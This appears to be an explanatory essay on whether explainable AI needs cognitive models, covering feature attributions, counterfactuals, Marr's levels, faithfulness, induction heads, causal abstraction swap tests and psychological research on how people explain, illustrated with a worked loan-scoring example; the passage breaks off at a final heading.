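# Does explainable AI need cognitive models?

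## What is being explained, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Some explanations score the inputs that mattered to a decision, some state what would have changed it, and others describe steps inside the system. Researchers do not agree on what makes one explanation better than another. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the usual evaluations relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Two philosophers, Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, looked for a firmer standard in cognitive science, where researchers explain the behaviour of people and animals by modelling the processing that produces it.

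### Why trained networks are opaque

The code of some older AI programs already contained the material for an explanation. MYCIN, an early 1970s research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules. It consists of simple units joined by numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Zednik pointed out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the final values of the weights. So they do not fully decide how the network solves its problem.

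Printing out the weights would not help much. They interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of others. The large language models discussed in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) have billions of them. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. For many leading systems, nobody outside the company has the weights, so outsiders can study only the behaviour. Even investigators with full access may be looking at the wrong thing, since deep networks often learn abstract representations that do not correspond to individual weights.

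This is what researchers mean when they call a system opaque, or a black box. Zednik adds that a system is always opaque *to somebody*. He takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines a system as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's role, so one explanation is unlikely to suit everyone. A teller using a bank's loan-risk system has to know that dates of birth are entered year first. The back-office employee who makes the decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about them counted, and a regulator wants to know whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. An engineer needs to know the variables between input and output, because those are the ones to change.

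### A refused loan, and ways to explain it

Take a lender whose system is small enough to work through by hand. It computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × savings

and the lender approves any applicant who scores above 0. An applicant with income 4, debt 3 and savings 0 scores 8 − 9 + 0 = −1, and the lender refuses the loan. The formula is transparent to anyone who has it. The applicant does not have it, and for a large network nobody could write down anything so short.

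A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its effect on one output. Here the attributions are +8 for income, −9 for debt and 0 for savings, and they add up to the score. They compare the applicant with a baseline, here an imaginary applicant with zero for every feature. Against an applicant with income 5, debt 2 and savings 1, who scores 5, the attributions for the same refusal are −2 for income, −3 for debt and −1 for savings. Changing the baseline has turned income from the applicant's strong point into a weakness, though both calculations are correct.

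A *counterfactual explanation* states what change to the input would have changed the output. If the debt were 2 instead of 3, the score would be 8 − 6 + 0 = +2, and the lender would approve. An income of 5 or savings of 2 would also have led to approval (each gives +1), so somebody has to decide which counterfactual to report.

A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, shown as highlighted regions. One method starts from the network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has been assigned a share of responsibility for that output. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the bright pixels may look like a 2, which is some evidence that the network responds to the digit. Zednik contrasts this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network that told friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. A saliency map for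 that network would probably have highlighted the clouds.

*Surrogate models* are simpler programs that imitate the original. LIME, one of the best-known XAI methods, fits a linear formula to a system's behaviour near a single input. Tree extraction trains a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests, to imitate the system over all its inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the first aim local and the second global. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as their example of a rejected loan application, while a global one describes the patterns present in general. Neither method guarantees that the imitation reaches its answers in the same way as the original.

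An *account of internal mechanisms* describes parts of the network and what they do. In image networks, researchers have searched for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit, and this way found units that respond to curves and groups of units that respond to dog heads. In language models, they have found "induction heads". When a word recurs in the text, an induction head finds the word that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that word.

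### Three questions about one refusal

The lending case is simple enough to pull apart three questions that often travel together.

What computation produced the refusal? Three multiplications and a sum, of which +8, −9 and 0 are an exact record.

An applicant who sees a 0 next to savings in the explanation may well decide that savings do not count, and stop putting money aside. That conclusion is false even though the attribution is accurate, because savings of 2 would have secured the loan.

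Explanations also differ in what they let people predict or change. An applicant who hears only that a debt of 2 would have meant approval knows how to get the loan, but might also tell a neighbour with income 3, debt 2 and no savings to expect approval. The neighbour would score 6 − 6 + 0 = 0, and the lender would refuse because approval requires a score above 0. An engineer with the formula could predict both outcomes, and could also make the lender more lenient by changing the weight on debt from −3 to −2.

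Researchers have devised tests of prediction. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the system's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the correct answer is whatever the system does, even if the system is wrong, so for the neighbour it is "refused" even if the neighbour would have repaid in full. *Counterfactual simulation* has two forms. In the original, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and has to say what must change to get a different output. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) keeps that version. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal supply the changed input themselves and ask the person what the system will do with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the test in the same way. An applicant who already has the counterfactual about debt can pass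 the original test by repeating it, but fail the second because they don't know what the system would do with savings of 2.

### Two senses of "cognitive model"

Budding and Zednik use "cognitive model" as cognitive scientists do, to mean an abstract mathematical or computational description of the processes that run on a system's hardware and cause its behaviour. In a person, that hardware is the brain. A *cognitive model of the system* is a researcher's model of the internal processing steps that produce the behaviour of an AI system, such as a neural network. Calling the model "cognitive" does not imply that the network thinks, and Budding and Zednik state that artificial intelligence need not closely resemble human or animal intelligence.

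Researchers can also model the people who use XAI. A *cognitive model of the user* describes how a person interprets an explanation and draws conclusions from it. For the lender, this would be a theory of why applicants read a 0 next to savings as "savings do not count", and it might be precise enough to predict how many of them will.

Both of these belong to a researcher, whereas the applicant's own belief about the lender is a *mental model*, the picture of the AI system that a user carries in their head. The terms are easy to confuse because psychologists sometimes call mental models "cognitive models" too. Budding and Zednik distinguish, in a footnote, between the model that a scientist uses to explain behaviour and a mental representation that drives the behaviour of whoever has it. So "XAI needs cognitive models" could mean that XAI needs better science of networks or better science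 of their users, which are different research programmes.

### Marr's levels

Much of the discussion about what a model of the system would have to describe draws on David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who studied vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr distinguishes three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, and introduces them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

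The *computational* level concerns what the machine does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to them. A register might use Arabic numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry. Roman numerals would require a much more awkward procedure. The level of *hardware implementation* concerns what physically carries out the procedure. A child adding columns on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register on different hardware. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, since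 each leaves a wide choice at the next.

Zednik recasts the scheme for XAI as questions about what, why, how and where. For the lender, *what* is the mapping from income, debt and savings to a score. *Why* concerns the pattern in the world that the mapping follows, presumably that past applicants with large debts repaid less often. *How* is the procedure that computes the score, and more than one procedure can produce the same scores. One program could multiply each input by its weight and add the results. Another could subtract debt from income, double the difference, subtract debt once more and add savings. For the refused applicant, the second program gives 2 × (4 − 3) − 3 + 0 = −1, the same score as the first. The two agree on every other applicant as well, so we can't tell them apart by their outputs. But only the second computes income minus debt, a quantity that an engineer could find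 and alter. *Where* is the chip or data centre on which the program runs.

Budding and Zednik place cognitive models at the algorithmic level, so a cognitive model of the lender's system should show which of the two programs is running. Explanations at the computational level are less demanding but can still be informative. Language models are trained to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues cite a result from this work in which the 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This explanation accounts for a pattern of errors without anyone examining the network's internals, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 counts.

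Confusing the levels can also produce disputes with little substance. Researchers studying networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) had disagreed about whether different networks learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with different circuits share a solution at a more abstract level, and draws on Marr to explain why the earlier analyses differed.

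### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We refused your application because you changed jobs twice last year." Many people would accept that explanation, even though the formula contains nothing about jobs.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for what is wrong here. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the AI system computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. The letter is plausible and unfaithful. The output of any add-on text generator that learned to explain decisions by imitating explanations people wrote may be too, since its training rewards sounding right. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation,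 and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that the recipient of an explanation wants to understand how the decision came about, not to be persuaded that it was correct.

Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a contrived case in which a program highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, and they make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Better decisions by users therefore cannot alone establish that an explanation is faithful.

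It is less clear how to establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to rate explanations, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They list the assumptions behind the usual tests without defending them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but the lender's two programs are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will differ from the model on some inputs. So it makes sense to measure faithfulness by degree, but there is no agreed measure yet. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with different tests resting on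 different assumptions and conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

### Three positions

On a *model-level account*, an explanation is good because of how it relates to the AI system, regardless of who reads it. Budding and Zednik's call for cognitive models of the system is an example. On a *psychological account*, an explanation is good because of what it does to a person's understanding, which is why Tim Miller's review of the social sciences begins with how people explain things to one another. By a *functional criterion*, an explanation is good if it helps a person or program predict or do something, which the simulation tests are meant to measure.

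## The case for cognitive models of the AI system

Budding and Zednik call for cognitive models of the AI system, not of its users. They argue that people can't trust a system unless they can predict and control it, that established XAI methods usually support only prediction or only control, and that a cognitive model would support both.

### Prediction and control

Budding and Zednik take their standard of trustworthiness from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. On their reading, the guidelines require that people can accurately describe what a system does and can control it. A bank subject to anti-discrimination rules is unlikely to trust a credit-scoring program if it can't predict that the program will treat women and men equally. If a carmaker's vision software sometimes misses cyclists, the carmaker has to know how to fix the problem as well as accurately forecast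 how often it will happen.

The control they have in mind goes beyond switching the system off and includes "surgical" interventions, which change a particular element inside the system to change its behaviour in a predictable way. The carmaker could instead retrain the software on more pictures of cyclists without learning anything about how it works. Budding and Zednik's argument depends on this blunter kind of control being insufficient for trust, but they don't explain why it would be.

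### What existing methods leave out

Some XAI methods work "top-down", from the system's behaviour. LIME gets its linear formula by making many small changes to one input, such as hiding patches of a photograph, and recording how the output changes. The boundary between images that a network labels "cat" and other images may be very convoluted, but near any one image a straight line often approximates it fairly well, and the formula shows which patches matter most there. Tree extraction, which imitates the system over all its inputs, also needs only the system's outputs, so both methods can be useful when a company keeps its system secret.

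Budding and Zednik argue that a formula or a decision tree can match a network's outputs without matching their causes. Suppose LIME indicates that pointy ears were important for the label "cat". The network may contain a representation of pointy ears and use it to reach that label, or it may do something else that gives similar answers for similar pictures. An engineer who wanted to change how the network treats ears would not know which part to alter.

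Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, give examples of how easily people can read a cause into LIME's output. In one, they used LIME to explain an image classifier's labels for a picture of a puppy doing its taxes. For the label "toilet tissue", LIME highlighted a long paper receipt, which does look like toilet tissue, but also much of the puppy's head. They expect most people to accept the receipt as the explanation and ignore the head. In a picture of a pug wrapped in a blanket, LIME highlighted exactly the same area for "bath towel", the classifier's best guess, as for "three-toed sloth", its fourth. Anyone who found the highlighting convincing for "bath towel" should be less convinced after seeing that it was the same for "three-toed sloth".

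"Bottom-up" methods start with the system's parts. One of them is feature visualisation, the search for an artificial image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If it shows that a unit detects dog heads, suppressing or boosting that unit might change how the network classifies dogs. Zednik describes an intervention of this kind by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings. They identified the units associated with trees and switched them off, which removed the trees without spoiling the pictures. Switching off units that produced unwanted textures improved the pictures.

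Visualisation alone doesn't establish much. A unit can respond to pointy ears and still have no influence on the answer "cat", which is why Bau and colleagues had to switch units off to find out. The artificial images can also be hard to interpret. Budding and Zednik's main complaint, however, is that we can know what one unit or a small group of units detects and still know little about how it interacts with the rest of the network, so we can rarely predict the network's overall behaviour.

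### Fitting the behaviour and the parts

A good cognitive model has to fit both the AI system's behaviour and whatever produces it. Researchers can run such a model to get predictions, and they can change one of its parameters to see how the predictions change. If the parameter corresponds to something in the system, changing that thing should have the same effect. The parameters in LIME's formula do not correspond to anything in the system, and the image that most activates a unit does not generate predictions about the whole network.

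Budding and Zednik argue that an approach developed for people and animals can also work for software. The task is similar, they say, because brains and neural networks are both complicated nonlinear systems that learn from and adapt to their environments. Networks should be easier to study in some respects. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can measure everything in a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain.

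Cognitive scientists also have strategies for coming up with models. One, which Gerd Gigerenzer called "tools-to-theories", is to take an algorithm that engineers already use for a similar task and look for signs that the brain uses it too. Another, which Robert Cummins called functional analysis, is to break a complex ability into simpler ones until each is simple enough to identify with a particular part of the system. Budding and Zednik think that two recent methods for studying neural networks follow these strategies, though perhaps not deliberately.

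### Induction heads

Their example of functional analysis is *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out which parts of a network do what and how they combine to produce its behaviour. The ability in question is next-word prediction. One component of it is in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the text the model is reading, with no change to its weights. Elhage and colleagues looked for the source of this ability in the smallest network that had it, and found induction heads. (A head is a component that carries information from earlier words in a text to the current one.)

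If a story mentions "Professor Adeyemi" and, a page later, the text so far ends with "Professor", the induction head makes "Adeyemi" more likely as the next word because it followed "Professor" last time. This procedure doesn't depend on who Adeyemi is, and it would work just as well for a made-up name.

The researchers also found induction heads in larger language models. When they disabled these heads to test whether they mattered there, in-context learning became significantly worse. Budding and Zednik conclude that this explanation meets both of their requirements, because the small network reproduces the behaviour and engineers can intervene on the heads.

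The result supports control better than it supports prediction. Knocking out the heads shows that in-context learning depends on them, but not that it consists only of copying B after A. In-context learning is also only one component of next-word prediction. Someone who knows about induction heads can predict that the model will probably complete the professor's name, but not how it will answer a medical question. Budding and Zednik fault feature visualisation for the same narrowness. They could reply that functional analysis is supposed to continue, component by component, until it covers the whole ability, but then the overall prediction they promise depends on all those further analyses.

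It's also debatable whether this research starts from behaviour. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) class mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up, because some of its founders proposed taking networks apart without prior theories and building upwards from the smallest pieces. They doubt that anyone can do this, since researchers must always choose which parts to examine and which behaviours to count as responses. If they are right, work on induction heads was both bottom-up and top-down, whatever its developers intended, which is roughly what Budding and Zednik claim.

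### Swapping an intermediate sum

*Causal abstraction analysis* starts with a guess about the algorithm a neural network uses. The guess takes the form of a causal model, which consists of variables and rules for how some of them determine others. The network is itself a causal model, with an enormous number of variables. The method tests whether the much smaller model is a faithful abstraction of the network, meaning that each variable in the smaller model plays the same causal role as some part of the network.

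Budding and Zednik explain it with an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. One hypothesis is that the network first computes X + Y and then adds Z. Under this hypothesis, it would compute 3 and then 6 for the input 1, 2, 3. The correct final answer doesn't support the hypothesis, because any other way of adding the numbers also gives 6.

The researchers search the network for a place, call it L, where the activity seems to encode X + Y. Then they run the network on another input, say 4, 6, 9, and record the activity at L. If the hypothesis is right, this activity encodes 10. Finally, they run the network on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activity at L with the recording. The network should add 10 to the original Z and output 13.

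This is the wrong answer for both inputs, whose true sums are 6 and 19, so the network has no reason to output 13 unless L plays the role that the hypothesis gives it. Other hypotheses about L lead to different outputs:

| What L encodes | Value recorded from 4, 6, 9 | Output for 1, 2, 3 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| X alone | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
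| The final sum | 19 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | none | 6 |

A single 13 could be a coincidence, so the test has to succeed on many pairs of inputs. If it does, the small model predicts both the network's answers and what happens when someone changes an intermediate step.

Merely finding the information in the network would be weaker evidence. Zednik discusses a study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that evaluate nested arithmetic, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network that works out each bracket separately should hold the value −1 just after reading the 3. A network that keeps a running total, flipping signs as it goes, should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such values out of the first one's activity, and the running total fitted better. But Zednik notes that it isn't clear how anyone could use this readout to change the network's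 behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that activity in a network represents something. The activity must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the thing. A readout checks the first condition, while the swap checks all three because it makes L represent 1 + 2 as 10 and the network then computes with 10.

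A swap could also distinguish the two lending programs that agree on every applicant. One of them subtracts debt from income as an intermediate step. This difference is 1 for the refused applicant, who has income 4, debt 3 and no savings, and 3 for an applicant with income 5 and debt 2. Replacing the 1 with this 3 in the refused applicant's calculation gives a score of 2 × 3 − 3 + 0 = 3, which means approval. The same swap can't be made in the other program, because it multiplies each input by its weight and never computes the difference.

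### Experiments without opening the box

Taylor and Taylor also want cognitive models of AI systems, but they would get them from behaviour alone. They point out that psychologists have done this with people since at least 1868, when Franciscus Donders used response times to separate stages of perception and choice. A psychologist starts with a hypothesis about how the mind processes information, designs inputs for which it predicts a particular pattern of responses, and rejects the hypothesis if the pattern does not appear. Taylor and Taylor think XAI has neglected this kind of experiment in favour of methods that generate explanations automatically and leave people to interpret them.

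Ku and colleagues give an example from models that process both images and text. If such a model represents many objects at once by features they share, such as colour and shape, then similar objects should interfere with one another. The models do behave this way, which can be seen without access to their internals. They easily spot an object with a distinctive feature, but get worse at finding a particular combination of features as the number of other objects grows. They also sometimes attach one object's colour to another's shape, as people do in memory experiments.

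So a top-down method can provide evidence about causes, and Budding and Zednik's contrast is too sharp if it covers all top-down methods. It fits LIME and tree extraction better than it fits a controlled experiment. But even a very good behavioural experiment does not locate the part of the network that an engineer should change, and it could not distinguish between the two lending programs.

For many AI systems, outsiders have no alternative to cognitive models. Ku and colleagues adapted a psychological test of implicit associations for GPT-4. When asked directly whether women are bad at management, the model cautiously advised against stereotyping. But when asked to choose between "Julia" and "Ben" for each word in a list, it often paired Julia with "home" and "wedding" and Ben with "office" and "management". A regulator without access to the weights could run this test but not a swap.

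Vilas and colleagues draw on cognitive neuroscience, where some researchers hoped that a detailed enough map of the brain would reveal how it produces thought. Critics say that these mapping projects "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because parts of the brain rarely match up one to one with mental abilities. Vilas and colleagues recommend working on several levels at once, so that findings on each level narrow the possibilities on the others. For example, to explain how a language model completes "The capital of France is", they sketch an algorithm that boosts words associated with France, with capitals and with the combination, then adds up the boosts and picks the word with the highest total. They then ask which layers could do the boosting. They also judge a test by how likely it is to rule out a proposed mechanism that the model doesn't use. The sum with the swapped value does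 well by this standard, since rival hypotheses predict different numbers.

### What counts as an explanation of the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define the kind of explanation that mechanistic interpretability should produce. It should be "model-level", meaning that it concerns the neural network itself, not the surrounding software that selects words or calls other tools. It should refer to real entities in the network, not convenient fictions, and give an unbroken causal chain from input to output. It should also be falsifiable, which their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines as yielding testable predictions.

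They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has *explanatory* faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own, layer by layer. A decision tree extracted from a network could reproduce all of its outputs without matching any of its intermediate steps. The demand for explanatory faithfulness is much the same as Budding and Zednik's, but it doesn't rely on their argument from trust.

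The restriction to the network weakens that argument. People generally deal with complete systems, in which a language model may search the web, run programs or exchange messages with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that explaining the network alone may not be enough to understand how such a system behaves. If so, a correct cognitive model of one component would not be enough to fully predict or control the system.

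### Who needs control?

Zednik's earlier work gives reason to doubt that everyone who wants an explanation needs one that supports intervention. He matches his four questions to the people involved with a loan-risk system. Tellers mostly ask *what*. Back-office staff, regulators and applicants mostly ask *why*, and Zednik thinks the answer often lies outside the system, in the facts about people and money that it has learned to track. *How* and *where* matter mainly to the system's creators, because they have to change it.

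A simple feature attribution may serve a teller well. If an applicant's risk score looks far too high, and date of birth has a large effect on the score while surname has almost none, the cause is more likely to be a wrongly formatted date than a misspelt name. An engineer may need to look inside the system. Zednik imagines a system that has combined many inputs into a category resembling "foolhardy" and applies it to someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme. A bank employee might see nothing unusual in the application. To correct the system, the engineer would want to find that category and learn how it affects the score.

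Budding and Zednik could answer that trust requires only that someone has control. Train passengers can't repair the brakes, but they rely on people who can. This seems right, but it makes cognitive models a standard only for the explanations that engineers use, and leaves open what explanations an applicant or a teller should get. Even for engineers, the case depends on targeted changes working better than retraining, which needs to be tested by experiment.

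### Does "cognitive" add anything?

In the addition example, the cognitive model is a causal model with a few variables. It describes the network at a level between its individual units and its overall behaviour. Vilas and colleagues say that descriptions of algorithms can take the form of causal models, so one could accept the whole example without calling the model "cognitive".

Researchers also disagree about where the cognitive level is. Budding and Zednik place cognitive models at Marr's algorithmic level and give induction heads as an example, while Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation, alongside the activity of individual neurons. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that these levels are not clearly distinct in neural networks. If so, it can't matter very much which of the two an explanation is assigned to.

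The comparison with cognitive science is more useful for finding a model than for defining a good explanation. The swap test can only check an existing hypothesis, and tools-to-theories and functional analysis are ways to come up with one. Defining a good explanation as a "cognitive model" adds little to defining it as a causal model that matches the network's intermediate steps.

It does add the requirement that the model be abstract. Without it, an exact copy of the network would qualify, because a copy reproduces every output and an engineer can intervene on any part of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how abstract the model should be depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor it. The right amount of detail therefore varies between people, even if the facts about the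 network are the same for everyone. This is awkward for a strict model-level account, on which the quality of an explanation does not depend on its readers.

### A correct model that nobody understands

Budding and Zednik state that a cognitive model does not have to be interpretable, that is, fairly small and simple, with parts that mean something to a human investigator. Interpretability makes a model easier to develop and use, but many of the best models in cognitive science lack it, including some that are neural networks.

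So a cognitive model could be correct without helping the refused applicant understand the decision. Zednik had already accepted something like this, suggesting that XAI may have to rely more on mathematical approximations that have no everyday interpretation, as much of cognitive science now does. He grants that applicants should know why a lender refused them, but thinks society could sometimes protect their rights in other ways, such as through an expert witness's testimony in court. The applicant would then be trusting the expert, which may be reasonable but is not the same as understanding the decision. People who hold a psychological account will say that the explanation has not yet succeeded.

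Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the possibility that the expert would not understand either. They define *alien concepts* as concepts that matter to a network's computation but that people could not grasp even with effort and a good translation. If networks rely heavily on such concepts, a model could match every intermediate step without helping anyone understand the network. Under their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", people can understand everything important about how such systems behave, or, in a weaker version, most of it. They present the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. They think mechanistic interpretability depends on it, and that researchers should reconsider their direction if even the weaker version turns out to be false.

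### Scale, localisation and side effects

Budding and Zednik have their own doubts about the two methods. An ability may not be located in any particular part of a network. If it involves many layers, researchers may only be able to describe how it works in terms that are very hard to follow.

Interventions can also have side effects. Disabling the induction heads changes how a model learns from context, but Budding and Zednik warn of "catastrophic interference", in which a change made for one purpose badly disrupts other abilities. An intervention may also fail to have its intended effect. Vilas and colleagues cite research on a GPT model in which researchers knew which layers carried a fact but could not edit the fact effectively by changing those layers. They suspect that the researchers had found the right layers without working out what those layers did.

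Scale may be the hardest problem for causal abstraction. There are only a few obvious ways to add three numbers, and researchers can test them one by one. For next-word prediction, there could be too many possible causal models to search. Budding and Zednik hope that algorithms known from engineering will narrow the search, as they have in cognitive science. But as Zednik observes, machine learning is appealing partly because it finds solutions people would be unlikely to think of. Those solutions will not be among the known algorithms.

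## The case for starting from how people explain

Supporters of a psychological account think that XAI should start by studying the people who receive explanations, since even a correct cognitive model of the AI system may not help them understand it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) is an influential statement of this view. In it, Miller, a computer scientist, reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another.

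### What people ask for

Miller complains that most XAI researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. He and his colleagues had looked at a small sample of XAI research and found that it typically did not build on social science. Miller describes this situation with a borrowed phrase, "the inmates running the asylum". He thinks intuition is a poor guide because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't.

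His own review draws on a survey of more than 250 publications. It focuses on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened and highlights four findings.

People ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, even when they leave the second half unsaid. Miller calls the alternative the *foil*. The refused applicant has income 4, debt 3 and no savings. Suppose the applicant has a sister with the same income but debt 2, and a colleague with the same debt but income 5, and neither has savings. The sister scores 2 and the colleague scores 1, so the lender approves both. The answer to "Why did you refuse me and not my sister?" is "debt", and the answer to "Why did you refuse me and not my colleague?" is "income", although the computation behind the refusal is the same. The foil also helps with the problem that feature attributions depend on a baseline, because it supplies one. The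 attribution is −3 for debt compared with the sister and −2 for income compared with the colleague, with 0 for everything else in each case.

People also select from an event's causes when they explain it. The complete cause of the refusal would include every weight, the cut-off, the history of the lender's data and the reasons the applicant borrowed money, but nobody wants all that. As Miller points out, most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops without going back to the Big Bang. They pick one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones.

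His third finding is that probabilities "probably don't matter". Miller accepts that people care whether an explanation is likely to be true, but he argues that causes explain better than statistics do. If the lender wrote, "Most people with your level of debt miss payments," the applicant would probably want to know why.

Finally, explanation is social, because people choose what to say based on what they think the listener believes. An applicant who already knows that debt counts against them, but thinks savings are irrelevant, should hear about savings. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. After a few more questions, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. The program replies that it only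 classifies arthropods, which the user would not have learned from seeing the legs highlighted in the picture.

### Colliding balls and sick aliens

Some of the evidence for contrastive thinking comes from eye movements. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues that Miller describes, participants watched two balls collide and then one of them go through a gate or miss it. Eye-tracking showed that when participants judged what would have happened without the collision, they traced the path the ball would have taken. People can do this because they know roughly how balls move. A loan applicant doesn't know even roughly how a lender's program works, and so needs help to work out what would have happened otherwise.

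Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes, a bias that could affect which causes they select. Student participants played doctor to an alien with two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that each cause one. When participants had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease more satisfying. This could be sensible, since having one disease is usually more likely than having two.

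In a second experiment, 144 participants also learned how common each disease was, with different frequencies for each group of 18. In the most extreme group, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If those two diseases are independent, about 610 × 620 / 750 ≈ 504 aliens have both, so the pair is ten times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 39% of the group chose the single disease. Across all groups, Lombrozo found that participants took the frequencies into account about as much as they should, but acted as if the single disease had started out roughly four times as likely as the pair.

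The preference also seems to have distorted people's beliefs about the facts. In a third experiment, participants saw pictures of aliens who had tested positive or negative, then estimated how common each disease was. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, people who had still chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo thinks the choice of explanation came first, because people overestimated only when the single disease was unlikely.

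It is unclear how far this applies to loan decisions. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a later study of 544 adults, found that the preference for simple explanations was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as with the aliens. The preference was modest when the two causes together produced a single effect, and it reversed with another causal structure. A loan refusal is a single effect with several contributing causes, so applicants may not favour one-cause explanations as strongly as Lombrozo's students did.

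### Thinking that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next, they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

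Psychologists have several ideas about why this happens. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. For example, someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" does not want to hear about radio waves. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so the drop in ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, not just the discovery of particular gaps.

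Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. AI could make these problems worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a recent essay, predicts that as answers from outside sources become easier to get, people will increasingly overestimate how deeply they understand things.

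So when users of XAI say they understood an explanation, that is weak evidence that they did. The applicant may feel satisfied with "your debt was too high", then find that they can't say how much debt would have been acceptable, or whether a higher income would have made up for it.

### Helping users explain to themselves

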